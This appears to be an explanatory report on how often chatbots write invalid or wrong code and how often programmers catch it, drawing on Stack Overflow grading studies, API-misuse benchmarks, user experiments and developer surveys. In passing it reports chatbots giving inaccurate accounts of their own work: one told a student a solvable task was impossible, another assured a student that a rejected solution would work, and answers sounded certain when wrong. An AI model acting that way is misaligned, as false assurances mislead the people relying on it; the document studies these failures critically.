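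Such a benchmark now exists, at least in outline. Forum member Nathan Curtis wrote HALMark (Home Assistant LLM Code Safety Benchmark) and introduced it in the discussion about "scarily good" YAML as a list of "THOU SHALT NOTs". It then had about 40 entries, with six more under consideration. Curtis adds an entry whenever a model makes a new kind of mistake, and he advises users to have their agent read the list before writing any code. Used this way, HALMark is more a set of instructions than a test. Curtis reported that his own agent now made only obscure mistakes, but he gave no scores for particular models.

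*Hermes Agent connected with Home Assistant* shows the list in use. A user had given an agent read-only access to Home Assistant's logs and configuration, and had cleared hundreds of logged errors in a day with its advice. The user then added HALMark to the agent's instructions at Curtis's urging. Each HALMark entry has a number, and the agent sorts the faults it finds into "hard fails" and "soft fails", which can go unnoticed, such as a template that returns the wrong type of value. The agent must ask about unclear device names instead of guessing, change only the lines at fault, and treat anything missing from the official documentation as nonexistent. That last rule will stop many invented functions, but it will sometimes reject working code because Home Assistant's manual does not list every Python method that a template can use.

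The user posted the agent's review of 500 lines of scripts. The agent found no hard failures but warned that a template announcing the current artist could cause an error if the music player had stopped and the artist's name was empty. The risk is real, but the agent probably got the symptom wrong for the announcement itself. A Jinja template prints this kind of empty value as the word "None" in a sentence, so the speaker would announce a playlist from "None" and no error would appear in the log.

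## Studies that graded chatbot answers to forum questions

To estimate how often a chatbot's code fails, researchers have given chatbots questions from Stack Overflow and graded the replies. The best-known such study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions. It found incorrect information in 52% of the answers, though invalid code made up only a small part of the incorrect information.

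### Grading 517 answers

Kabir and colleagues took a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow's posts and ranked the questions by views. They drew similar numbers from the most-viewed tenth, the middle and the least-viewed tenth. About half the questions dated from before ChatGPT's release, and the sample had nearly equal numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions. A classifier with 78% accuracy first sorted the questions by type, and the researchers then removed those it had misclassified.

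This balance helps in comparing kinds of questions, but it makes the 52% a poor estimate for Stack Overflow as a whole. Questions from the few months after ChatGPT's release were nearly half the sample but only a small share of the site's posts. ChatGPT did worse on them, with errors in 58% of its answers, compared with 47% for older questions. It also did worse on less popular questions, with errors in 58% of answers to the least-viewed and 45% of answers to the most-viewed. The likely reason is that the training text contained more about old and popular topics. The type of question made no significant difference.

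For each question, the researchers pasted the title, body and tags into a new chat and kept the first reply. They asked no follow-up questions, so an error that ChatGPT would have fixed after one complaint still counted.

Two of the researchers then labelled the answers sentence by sentence. On the first 20 answers, their agreement was 0.45 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They merged and redefined labels until they reached 0.83 on 20 new answers, then divided the rest between them, so most answers were labelled by one person. The work took about 216 person-hours.

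The labellers compared each chatbot answer with the answer the asker had accepted, and consulted documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They do not mention compiling or running the code. An answer counted as correct only if no sentence in it contained an error, so a reply with working code and one misused term was counted among the 52% graded incorrect.

Accepted answers are an imperfect standard for grading chatbots. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), human evaluators read questions that had two answers each, and their choice of the better one matched Stack Overflow's 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. However, the evaluators saw only the text, while an asker can try the code. Kabir and colleagues also allowed for correct answers that differed from the accepted one, which should have limited the resulting grading errors.

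### Invalid code within the 52%

Kabir and colleagues sorted the errors into four types, and an answer could have more than one. Conceptual errors, where ChatGPT misunderstood the question, appeared in 54% of the incorrect answers. Factual errors, such as a made-up link or a false claim about what a function does, appeared in 36%, code errors in 28% and terminology errors in 12%. They divided the code errors into wrong logic, wrong use of an API (the functions and classes that a library offers to other programs), incomplete code and wrong syntax.

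The percentages have different bases, so the table below converts them into numbers of answers. The last two columns are estimates that assume one kind of code error per answer, although some answers had more.

| Error | Share reported | Answers, roughly | Share of all 517 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 52% of answers | 269 | 52% |
| Code error | 28% of incorrect answers | 75 | 15% |
| Wrong logic | 48% of code errors | 36 | 7% |
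| Wrong API, library or function use | 39% of code errors | 29 | 6% |
| Incomplete code | 11% of code errors | 8 | 2% |
| Wrong syntax | 2% of code errors | 1 or 2 | 0.3% |

Parse errors therefore affected perhaps one answer in 300. Invalid code in the broader sense was more common, because the API label includes nonexistent names. Kabir and colleagues write that ChatGPT often invented functions. But the label also covers code that runs but misuses real functions. Even if every API error and every incomplete program was invalid, the total would be about 39 answers, or 7 to 8% of the sample.

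In their discussion section, Kabir and colleagues say that 98% of ChatGPT's code examples were syntactically correct, 48% had wrong logic and 39% misused an API. This treats shares of the errors as shares of all the code. If it were right, nearly nine in ten code examples would be faulty, which hardly fits with only about 75 answers containing a code error. The table uses the figures from the paper's results section, which are more plausible.

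Many of the errors they describe would pass any parser or compiler. ChatGPT wrote loops with conditions like `while(i<0 && i>10)`, which no number can satisfy, so the loop never runs. Another program kept decreasing a variable until it divided by zero. The conceptual errors have even less to do with invalid code. When one person asked about a web page whose file-upload area did not work, ChatGPT suggested checking file paths and cross-site permissions, but the accepted answer was to add an `id` to the upload field in the HTML.

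Kabir and colleagues also tried GPT-4, which OpenAI released to paying users in March 2023. They randomly chose 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and GPT-4 answered 6 correctly. Its errors followed the same pattern as GPT-3.5's. The test does not give an overall error rate for GPT-4 because it left out every question that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. If GPT-4 had got all of those right and the same fraction of the rest, its error rate would have been about 37%. But with only 21 questions, the true fraction could easily have been anywhere from a tenth to a half.

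### Other gradings of early ChatGPT

A database blogger asked ChatGPT 40 questions about PostgreSQL and reported the results on May 9, 2023, in *Don't use ChatGPT to solve problems*, on the blog PostgreSQL When It's Not Your Job. Of the answers, 23 contained misleading or inaccurate information. Nine of those would, at best, have harmed performance. One recommended freeing disk space by deleting files from the write-ahead log, which PostgreSQL uses to recover after a crash. Deleting them could corrupt the database.

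The post's figure of 23 out of 40 (58%) is close to the 52% from Stack Overflow, but the post gives neither the questions nor the answers, and one person did the grading. Two commenters asked whether the model was GPT-4, and the only reply asked why GPT-4 should be any better at such questions. The post also doesn't report how many of the answers contained a query that PostgreSQL would have rejected. The worst advice was dangerous because the operating system would have deleted the files without an error.

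Other researchers got much better results from the same generation of models. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) reports a test of ChatGPT on 100 JavaScript and 100 Python questions. Two raters judged 71 of the JavaScript answers and 75 of the Python answers to be correct. ChatGPT did not answer 18 of the JavaScript questions, so 87% of the JavaScript answers it gave were correct.

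A different team, with a different Kabir, preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones for 97 of 130 questions. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (Kabir, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted or most popular human answers. The questions came from threads that programmers had cited in the Java files of GitHub projects, and 102 of them were plain coding tasks. These are presumably the kind of well-known problem that ChatGPT handles best. The raters also judged relevance, readability, comprehensiveness, informativeness and how easy the code was to reuse, but they did not rate correctness separately. The procedure for these 130 answers did not require anyone to compile the code.

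The code in one ChatGPT answer printed in the paper would not have compiled. The answer explains how to read a value from the Windows registry with JNA, a library that lets Java programs call Windows functions. It refers to `Advapi32Util.HKEY_CURRENT_USER`, which does not exist, because JNA defines that constant in the class `WinReg`. The second half of the answer, about writing to the registry, correctly uses `WinReg.HKEY_CURRENT_USER`. A reader who noticed the difference could fix the code by changing the class name.

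The same team also asked ChatGPT to revise 48 Java files from real projects, and only 22 of the revisions were correct. ChatGPT had to fit its code to existing classes, and the researchers compared its revisions with what the projects' own programmers had done. The task was harder and the grading stricter, so the study does not show how much each lowered the score.

Differences in grading probably explain much of the spread between these studies. *Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (2025), a review of published error rates, compares the 52% with an error rate of about 18% for GPT-3.5 on Python exercises with automatic tests. Such tests check only whether the code works, while Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues looked for errors in every sentence. The questions also differed, because exercises are usually self-contained and forum questions often depend on the asker's own files and settings.

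### API misuse in code that compiles

Code can call a real function, compile without complaint and still be unsafe. Java's `StringTokenizer.nextToken`, for example, returns the next word of a text:

```java
String first = new StringTokenizer(line).nextToken();
```

This works unless `line` is empty, which crashes the program. A careful programmer would first check `hasMoreTokens()`. Other kinds of API misuse leave files open or lose data.

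Zhong and Wang (2023), in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, tested how often models make such mistakes. Their benchmark, RobustAPI, consists of 1,208 Stack Overflow questions about 18 Java APIs, with 41 rules for using them. Some rules require a check before a call, some fix the order of calls, and others require error handling around a call. A static checker turns each answer into a tree of its grammatical parts, lists the calls in order and compares the list with the rules. These are the results when the prompt contained no worked example:

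| Model | Questions answered with compilable code | Misuse in compilable code | Misuse across all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1% | 63.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4 | 90.2% | 68.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama 2 | 9.0% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

GPT-4 misused APIs in its answers to 62% of all questions and in 69% of the answers that compiled. The paper's headline figure presents the 62% as a share of GPT-4's code. GPT-4 wrote compilable code more often than GPT-3.5 but also misused APIs more often. Llama 2, a free model from Meta, looks safe only because it rarely wrote any code. When Zhong and Wang added a worked example about an unrelated API, Llama 2 gave compilable code for 80% of the questions and misused the API in 61% of that code.

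Answers that did not compile are the ones closest to invalid code, and for GPT-4 they were under 10% of the total. That figure includes replies with no code at all, but it may also miss a good deal of invalid code. Zhong and Wang describe a checker that wraps a fragment in a class or method and builds a syntax tree. This requires parsing but no lookup of names. One of GPT-3.5's answers, which they print as an example of misuse, begins with this line:

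```java
PrintWriter writer = new PrintWriter("f.txt", true);
```

They fault the answer for not catching exceptions. But Java has no `PrintWriter` constructor that takes a file name and a true-or-false value, so a real compiler would reject the line. The version they present as correct adds the error handling and keeps the same constructor. GPT-3.5 probably confused it with `FileWriter`, which does accept those two arguments and uses `true` to mean "add to the end of the file". This version compiles and also closes the file:

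```java
try (PrintWriter writer = new PrintWriter(new FileWriter("f.txt", true))) {
    writer.write("text to append");
} catch (IOException e) {
    e.printStackTrace();
}
```

Some of the misuse that RobustAPI flags is harmless. One of its rules requires a call to `File.exists()` before `File.createNewFile()`, although `createNewFile` already checks whether the file exists and returns false if it does.

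The questions were also unusually hard. Zhong and Wang wanted cases in which people tend to make mistakes, so they kept only questions for which a human answer on Stack Overflow had misused the API. The human answers to these questions would therefore have shown close to 100% misuse. For Stack Overflow in general, Zhong and Wang cite an earlier finding of misuse in 31% of code examples. Comparing GPT-4's 62% with that figure would be unfair because the questions were different.

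Including a correct example of the API in the prompt reduced misuse in compilable code from 63% to 39% for GPT-3.5 and from 69% to 54% for GPT-4. Describing the rules in plain language did not help GPT-3.5, which still misused the API in 65% of its compilable code. A user who wants safe file handling may therefore get better results by pasting in a good example than by describing the rules.

### Questions that models answered badly

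Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, looked for the causes of bad answers. They had two models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2, each answer 384 questions from before ChatGPT's release and 384 from after it. They then measured how similar each answer's text was to the accepted answer, on a scale from -1 to 1. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.64 and Llama 2 averaged 0.62, with no significant difference between the older and newer questions.

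This measure is a poor indicator of whether code is valid or correct. One question asked how to list all the keys in a Java map whose values are null. Llama 2's answer scored 0.89, but its code collected the values instead of the keys, so the user would have got a list of nulls. GPT-3.5 correctly answered another question by saying that Power BI could not export a fillable PDF form and suggesting alternatives, but its answer scored 0.10. To address this problem, Da Silva and colleagues had the models judge whether answers meant the same thing, but GPT-3.5's verdicts often differed from its earlier ones, and neither model's verdicts closely matched a human rater's.

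Among GPT-3.5's least similar answers, 40% were about frameworks and libraries and 21% were about programming languages themselves. Among its most similar answers, these proportions were almost reversed. The models did well on popular, standard library features and poorly on rarely used features and unwritten conventions. Both models did badly on many of the same questions.

Missing information again seems to have contributed to the low scores. Questions about libraries with low-scoring answers more often linked to outside material, which these models could not open, and more often contained only code, without an error message or the expected output. In one case, a user of the login library SuperTokens could not log out of an application. The browser was not saving the session cookie because the user had opened the page at `localhost` while the server ran at `127.0.0.1`, and browsers treat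 those as different sites. The models suggested checking the setup and the sign-out options.

The comparison does not show that missing information is the cause, since people may also post more links when a problem is difficult. Models that can open links and read a user's files no longer have one of these limitations, but nobody can learn an undocumented convention that way.

### How often people's snippets fail

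A chatbot's failure rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. In *From Query to Usable Code* (2016), Yang, Hussain and Lopes extracted 3 million code snippets from accepted answers in an April 2014 copy of Stack Overflow. They parsed every snippet. Of those that parsed, they compiled the C# and Java snippets and ran the JavaScript and Python ones. The percentages in the last column are calculated from newer parsing counts in *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality* (2026).

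| Language | Parsed (2016) | Compiled or ran (2016) | Parsed (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 16.0% | 0.1% compiled | |
| Java | 3.9% | 1.0% compiled | 53.3% |
| JavaScript | 65.9% | 20.0% ran | 70.0% |
| Python | 76.2% | 25.6% ran | 69.2% |
| Ruby | | | 55.5% |
| SQL | | | 46.1% |

These rates are low mainly because people on Stack Overflow write fragments. An answer may show only the line that needs changing, and the asker puts it into a program that already has the right imports and variables. Java's parser rejects a lone statement such as `List<?> list = (List<?>) object;` because it is not inside a class. Python accepts a lone statement but stops at any name the snippet does not define. Yang and colleagues give the example of a loop over `keySet`, a variable the snippet never creates. Some answers also contain pseudocode, which mixes the syntax of several languages and is meant only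 for people to read.

The definition of a snippet affects the result. Yang and colleagues counted everything that users had marked as code, including single words in the middle of a sentence. After they removed single words from the Java set, wrapped bare code in a class and added missing semicolons, the share that parsed rose from 4% to 19%. Only 3% compiled, because missing variables and classes are hard to fill in automatically. The newer study's figure of 53% is probably higher more because it collected and prepared snippets differently than because people's Java improved. In that study, too, only about 5% of all the Java snippets compiled.

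Code that runs does not necessarily answer the question. A single word such as `list` is a complete Python program that runs and does nothing. Yang and colleagues examined 50 random Python snippets that ran and found that 32 were single words and only 8 answered the question. Among 50 runnable snippets of more than one line, 33 answered the question, and 12 of the other 17 were correct but incomplete.

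GPT-4's 90% compile rate in RobustAPI cannot be compared with the 1% of human Java snippets that compiled, because the two studies prepared the code differently. Zhong and Wang's prompt asked for code in a fixed format, and their checker added any missing class or method. Yang and colleagues took whatever people had marked as code and first tried to compile it unchanged. Chatbots also tend to write whole programs even when the question is about one line, which raises their compile rate without making that line any better.

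In a fair comparison, the chatbot and the people would answer the same questions, and the researchers would extract and wrap their code in the same way. Both sets of code would need the asker's variables, tables and imports. The software versions should match the date of each answer. Yang and colleagues partly allowed for this by trying each Python snippet in Python 2 and then, if it failed to parse, in Python 3. Each SQL query would have to be tested on the database it was written for. A single parser would reject correct SQL Server code for using `TOP`, which may be one reason fewer than half of the human SQL snippets parsed. None of the studies above meets all these conditions.

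### Repetitions with newer models

Later researchers have mostly replaced human graders with language models. *StackEval* (2024) introduced a set of Stack Overflow questions, also called StackEval, and a second set, StackUnseen, which its developers planned to update with recent questions. A model grades the answers. The best model's answers to the older questions had an acceptance rate of 95.5%, according to PromptLayer's *Can LLMs Really Assist Coders*, and rates dropped noticeably on the newer ones.

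The grading model rejected 4.5% of answers, while Kabir and colleagues found errors in 52%. These figures are not directly comparable, because an answer can be acceptable and still contain a wrong sentence. The grading model was also right only 84.4% of the time, so its mistakes could outnumber its rejections. Still, the gap is so large that the 52% figure almost certainly no longer describes a good model's answers to well-known questions.

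Chatbots still do worse on new questions. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, on Stack Overflow questions about software projects. On questions asked after the model's training data ended, the average score fell from 6.97 to 5.97 for GPT-4o and from 6.59 to 5.44 for Claude. The paper attributes the drop to memorized training data. Another possible cause is that people now take easy questions to chatbots, so the ones that reach Stack Overflow may be harder. The two models graded the answers themselves and disagreed considerably. On questions about the projects' code, Claude's answers averaged 5.88 when Claude graded them and 7.21 when GPT-4o did. The drop is better evidence than the scores, because the same models graded the answers on both sides of the cutoff.

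Models did not import more obscure libraries when answering recent Python questions. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) compared the libraries that models imported for StackEval's Python questions with those they imported for 71 recent Python questions from StackUnseen. The two sets of libraries were about equally popular and well maintained. The comparison covered only the choice of library, and a model can still call a nonexistent method from a popular library.

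Nobody seems to have repeated Kabir and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence labelling with a model from 2025 or 2026, so there are no current figures to compare with their 2% for syntax and 39% for API use. Nor does anyone seem to have updated RobustAPI's misuse rates or the results for the 40 PostgreSQL questions. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) studied API misuse, as Zhong and Wang had, but with models that complete or fill in partly written code instead of answering questions. Automated tests with compilers and query parsers provide more recent rates for invalid code, but mostly on tasks that did not come from a forum.

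*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) classifies errors by whether the code would run, using 17 models' answers to requests for impossible or nonexistent things. Nearly half of the fabricated answers would have failed when the user tried to install, import or compile something. Another 43% would have compiled and run, and a false claim would have been the only sign of the error. The prompts made fabrication likely, and models treated a nonexistent package for JavaScript's npm registry as real 94% of the time. Most people on a forum ask about software that exists, so the split may be different for them.

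## How often readers notice the errors

Kabir and colleagues graded ChatGPT's answers and found incorrect information in 52% of them. They then had 12 programmers compare some of the graded answers with human answers. The programmers failed to recognize incorrect ChatGPT answers 39% of the time, and they preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time.

### Twelve programmers and eight questions

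Seven of the participants were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one was a software engineer. They had three to eight years of programming experience, and eight of them rated themselves proficient. Kabir and colleagues recruited them by word of mouth.

The researchers chose the eight questions at random from the 517 in the grading study. Three were about JavaScript, two about HTML and CSS, and one each about C++, PHP and Python. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had answered five of the eight incorrectly. For each question, participants read ChatGPT's answer and the human answer from Stack Overflow in random order, with the same formatting. They rated both from 1 to 5 for correctness and three other qualities, chose the one they preferred, and guessed which one ChatGPT had written.

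Participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. All 12 ran code from at least one answer. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, which left roughly four minutes per question to read two answers, check them and fill in the ratings.

Participants rated human answers as more correct than ChatGPT's, with averages of 4.4 and 3.2. But 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were incorrect, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ones they preferred would have been incorrect. Their preference for a ChatGPT answer therefore seems to have had little to do with its correctness, although the 77% is based on only about 20 choices.

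In interviews afterwards, ten participants said they had looked for flaws in the reasoning, and seven had looked up unfamiliar terms. Four had compared the two answers to see which made more sense, which someone using only a chatbot cannot do. When Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. But in the ratings, participants who knew a topic well were not significantly better at spotting errors in it. With 12 participants, though, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

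Kabir and colleagues observed that people often missed errors when checking an answer required running code or reading long documentation, but did not break down the caught and missed errors by type.

The experiment is good evidence that competent programmers in a hurry often miss errors, but the 39% figure is rough. If participants covered the questions evenly, they made about 35 judgments of incorrect answers. Even if those judgments were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. They were not independent, because each person judged several answers and there were only five different incorrect answers, so one unusually convincing answer could have changed the result considerably. The exact figure, 39.34%, also cannot be a simple share of the 56 pairs of answers that participants rated. It may be an average of each participant's own rate, in which case someone who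 judged two incorrect answers counted as much as someone who judged five.

### Whether running the code exposes the error

Invalid code should be the easiest error to catch, because the parser, compiler or database rejects it. All 12 participants ran code, but they still missed errors, probably mainly because few of ChatGPT's errors were invalid code. Invalid code appeared in at most 7 to 8% of the 517 answers, so the five incorrect answers in the experiment may not have included any.

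Invalid code can also go unnoticed because it produces no visible error. Web browsers ignore CSS that they do not recognize. If a chatbot writes `p { text-colour: red; }`, the text stays black and no error appears on the page, because the property is called `color`. In Python, a quick trial can miss a nonexistent name in a branch that doesn't run.

Correct code can also fail when a reader tests it. Someone who pastes a fragment of a correct answer into an empty file may get an error, and then has to work out whether the chatbot's code is wrong or the file is missing something the code needs.

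Readers can also find invalid code without running it. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*, had seven people judge human and GPT-3.5 answers to 40 Stack Overflow questions about Java and Python. One of them rejected a ChatGPT answer on the grounds that `Arrays::stream` does not work on a `char[]`, an array of characters, so the code could not compile. This is the same fault in miniature, with a version that works:

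```java
char[] letters = {'a', 'b', 'c'};
Arrays.stream(letters);        // does not compile
new String(letters).chars();   // compiles
```

The first attempt looks reasonable because `Arrays.stream` accepts arrays of whole numbers and of text. To notice the error, a reader has to know that the method does not accept `char` arrays, whereas a compiler finds it at once.

Participants in Xu and colleagues' study reported factual errors in 27% of ChatGPT's answers and 2% of the human ones. Nobody graded the answers separately, so the number of errors the participants missed is unknown.

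### From an error message to its cause

A person who knows that code has failed may still be unable to find out why. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) observed 37 students from an introductory Java course at the University of Hamburg in late 2023. The students had to write a few lines that would trigger a NullPointerException, the error Java raises when a program tries to use an object that isn't there, inside a class called `Dog`. Only one method did not guard against empty values, so the students had to trace the code to find it.

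A test program compiled and checked every attempt immediately, so nobody could overlook a failure. Students could also consult a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, and 23 did. Rahe and Maalej had designed the task to be hard for the model, and only 7 of the 80 solutions it produced were correct.

Students attempted the problem an average of 13 times, and about two thirds of the attempts did not compile. This figure includes code that students wrote themselves, so it is not an error rate for the chatbot. Among students who used the chatbot, the most common pattern was a failed attempt, then a request for new code, then another failed attempt. Only two prompts asked the chatbot to explain a generated answer that had turned out to be wrong.

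The chatbot sometimes contradicted the test program. After several wrong solutions, it told one student that the `Dog` class contained no fault, so the problem had no solution. The student decided that the experiment was a psychological trick and left. The chatbot assured another student that a solution would work, although the test program had already rejected it. Rahe and Maalej worry that beginners may believe a chatbot over their own instructor, though the chatbot told only one student that the task was impossible.

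One student got a correct solution from the chatbot but needed nine more minutes to submit it successfully. The chatbot had declared the method `static`, which makes it belong to the class as a whole. The test program rejected it with the message that it "is a class method, but it should be an instance method". The message was accurate, but the student didn't understand it because the course had not yet covered class methods. The student pasted the message into the chat, and the chatbot's next version left out `static`. But the student copied only the lines inside the method and kept the old first line, which still contained the word, then repeatedly told the chatbot that the error was still there.

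More experienced programmers had similar trouble with larger programs. Hyun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT*, gave 36 people with at least two years of Python experience 70 minutes to write code with ChatGPT, using models from GPT-3.5 to o1. Everyone received tests to run. Of the 12 who worked on short, separate problems, 10 passed every test. The other 24 had to build an online shop from five classes that depended on one another. They passed an average of about 83 of the shop's 128 tests, and the lowest score was 16.

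Hyun and colleagues counted 791 errors, of which 116 were parts that nobody had written. They sorted the other 675 by symptom and cause. Of these, 420 were runtime errors, which stop the program with a message, and 255 (38%) were logic errors, which give a wrong result without a message. Participants could see the logic errors only because the tests compared the program's output with the correct output.

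Dividing 791 by the paper's total of 6,336 tests would understate the error rate, because that total includes 100 tests per person for a second program, which most of the 24 people never reached.

A runtime error's message shows where the program stopped, and the cause may be elsewhere. In 82 of the 675 errors, ChatGPT had stored plain lists or dictionaries where the design called for objects of another class. This short example has the same fault:

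```python
class Shop:
    def __init__(self):
        self.products = []

    def add_product(self, name, price):
        self.products.append({"name": name, "price": price})

    def total(self):
        return sum(p.price for p in self.products)
```

An empty shop correctly reports a total of 0. Once the shop contains a product, `total` fails with `AttributeError: 'dict' object has no attribute 'price'`, and Python points to the last line. Changing that line to `p["price"]` removes the error. But if the rest of the program expects `Product` objects, the cause is in `add_product`, and the next function to use the list will fail as well.

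Nearly half of the runtime errors were ValueErrors, which Python programs raise when a value is unsuitable. Many came from faulty checks that ChatGPT wrote, including 66 from patterns meant to recognize valid text such as email addresses. Someone who is told that an address is invalid will naturally look at the address first, even though the mistake is in the pattern.

Another 82 of the 675 errors belonged to types that appeared while ChatGPT was fixing something else. It dropped existing conditions, renamed functions, changed the order of arguments, or moved a function to a different class. The damage was usually in code not directly connected to the fault, so a person who reran only the failed test would have missed it.

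Participants also accepted bad recommendations. Some used a prompt that asked for several alternative solutions, and ChatGPT tended to apply their detailed requirements only to the first. It then recommended the second or third, which contained conditions it had invented, and participants generally took the advice. Participants had to work out what was wrong alone and under time pressure, whereas three researchers looked for the causes of all these errors. They independently examined each error using the code, the chat log and, where available, a screen recording, then met to settle disagreements.

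### Recognizing a chatbot's answer

A forum respondent who suspects that an answer came from a chatbot can check it more carefully. In 2023, people were fairly good at telling ChatGPT's answers from human ones. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study identified the ChatGPT answer for 86% of the questions, and those in Kabir and colleagues' study did so 81% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because both groups saw a human answer beside the ChatGPT one and knew that one of the two came from a chatbot. A respondent usually sees a single answer without that hint, so identifying a chatbot's answer on a forum must be harder.

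Most participants relied on style, mentioning formal language, good grammar, and a layout with a heading, a body and a summary. Seven of the 12 in Kabir and colleagues' study also mentioned length, which is a less reliable clue than it seems. ChatGPT's answers were longer on average in that study. In Xu and colleagues' larger collection of 624 questions, human answers were nearly twice as long on average as ChatGPT's, although ChatGPT's answer was longer in slightly more than half of the pairs. One of Xu and colleagues' participants still described human answers as usually short.

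Style is also easy to change with a prompt, and newer models write differently from GPT-3.5, so neither percentage is likely to hold today. Kabir and colleagues' participants recognized most of ChatGPT's answers but still missed 39% of the incorrect ones.

Five of those participants said they had recognized ChatGPT's answers by strange or impossible errors, so they noticed the errors before they identified the likely author. An invented function may help readers recognize a chatbot's answer on a forum in the same way, since a person who has used a library is unlikely to recommend a method that it never had.

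### Confidence, votes and trust

ChatGPT's tone may make its errors harder to notice. Kabir and colleagues compared the wording of 2,000 ChatGPT answers and the matching human answers. They found that ChatGPT sounded more confident, often using phrases like "this will certainly fix it", while human answers more often included warnings about side effects.

*Always Nice and Confident, Sometimes Wrong* (Li, Mynatt and colleagues, 2023) draws on 1,758 Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for programming, from its release on November 30, 2022 to the end of April 2023. Programmers praised ChatGPT as fast, clear and thorough, and found it more respectful than Stack Overflow. They doubted its reliability because it sounded confident even when it was wrong and had no equivalent of Stack Overflow's votes.

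Li and colleagues drew these themes from the 100 most popular posts and another 100 chosen at random. The themes describe what people on Reddit chose to write about in ChatGPT's first five months. They don't measure how often anyone caught an error.

Votes are only as reliable as the voters' checking. Participants in Kabir and colleagues' study preferred an incorrect ChatGPT answer to the accepted human one roughly 15 times out of 35. If they had been voting, those incorrect answers would have gained votes. A vote from someone who has run the code on the right version of the right database is more reliable, but Stack Overflow displays all votes alike.

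### The Stack Overflow Developer Survey

Stack Overflow's 2025 annual survey of programmers ran from May 29 to June 23 and received 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). It found that 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, with only 3% trusting it highly. A year earlier, 43% had trusted it, according to VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax* (2025). Some of that drop may come from a change in the answer choices. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) notes that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option, which would have drawn some people away from the other answers.

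In 2025, 66% of respondents reported frustration with "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", the most common complaint, and 45% complained about the time it took to debug AI-generated code. The two groups overlap, and the survey did not measure how many hours respondents spent debugging. "Almost right" covers both a query that the database rejects and one that returns the wrong rows. People can report only the errors they eventually noticed, so the 66% figure does not reflect those they missed.

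Stack Overflow (2026) changed the question the next year. It asked "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents", and then specified "as part of your workflow". Of 30,903 people who took the survey, 14,304 answered this question:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
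| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| "Not sure / I do not use AI tools" | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four trusting answers and reports that trust rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year. The comparison is unsound because the two questions offered such different answers. Someone who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools in 2025 could honestly say in 2026 that they trusted the output when they could easily verify it. Trust may well have risen, since the models improved a lot, but these two questions can't show by how much.

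For nearly half of those who answered, trust thus depended on easy verification. That is often reasonable for invalid code, because a compiler or a database checks it. To catch a wrong result, the programmer needs a test or has to know what the right answer looks like. In the 2026 survey, 66% of the AI users used coding agents, which can fix rejected lines before anyone sees them. Wrong results therefore probably make up a larger share of the errors left for people to find.

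Some people go back to the forum to check AI answers. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 16% said they visited the site more to check the source of an AI answer, down from the year before, while 64% said they visited less for simple questions. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), three in four people in the 2025 survey would still ask another person for help when they did not trust an AI's answer, though that person might be a colleague rather than a stranger on a forum.

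The survey is voluntary, and Our World in Data points out that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see it. Programmers who have stopped visiting the site are therefore the least likely to be counted, so the true share who now visit less often may be higher than 64%.

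## How developers get a chatbot to repair its own code

When a chatbot's code fails, the user can ask the same chatbot to repair it. Such requests appear in CodeChat, a dataset of 587,568 conversations about programming from April 2023 to July 2025, with 1.7 million code snippets. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to have their chats published. The detailed results below come from an earlier version of CodeChat with 82,845 conversations, mostly with models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations.

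In that version, 68% of conversations had more than one turn, but most of the extra turns were not repairs. The researchers labelled 400 pairs of consecutive prompts by the user's reason for sending the second. The user had moved on to a different problem in 37.8% of the pairs, added a requirement missing from the first prompt in 14.8%, and wanted another feature in 12.8%.

### Checking the snippets

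The researchers checked 63,685 snippets from the chatbot's first replies, using a different static checker for each language. Here, "syntax error" means a parse error.

| Language | Checker | Snippets | Syntax error | Most frequent sign of something missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Pylint | 32,586 | 8.0% | Undefined variable, 30.8% |
| JavaScript | ESLint | 10,128 | 14.4% | Undefined variable, 75.3% |
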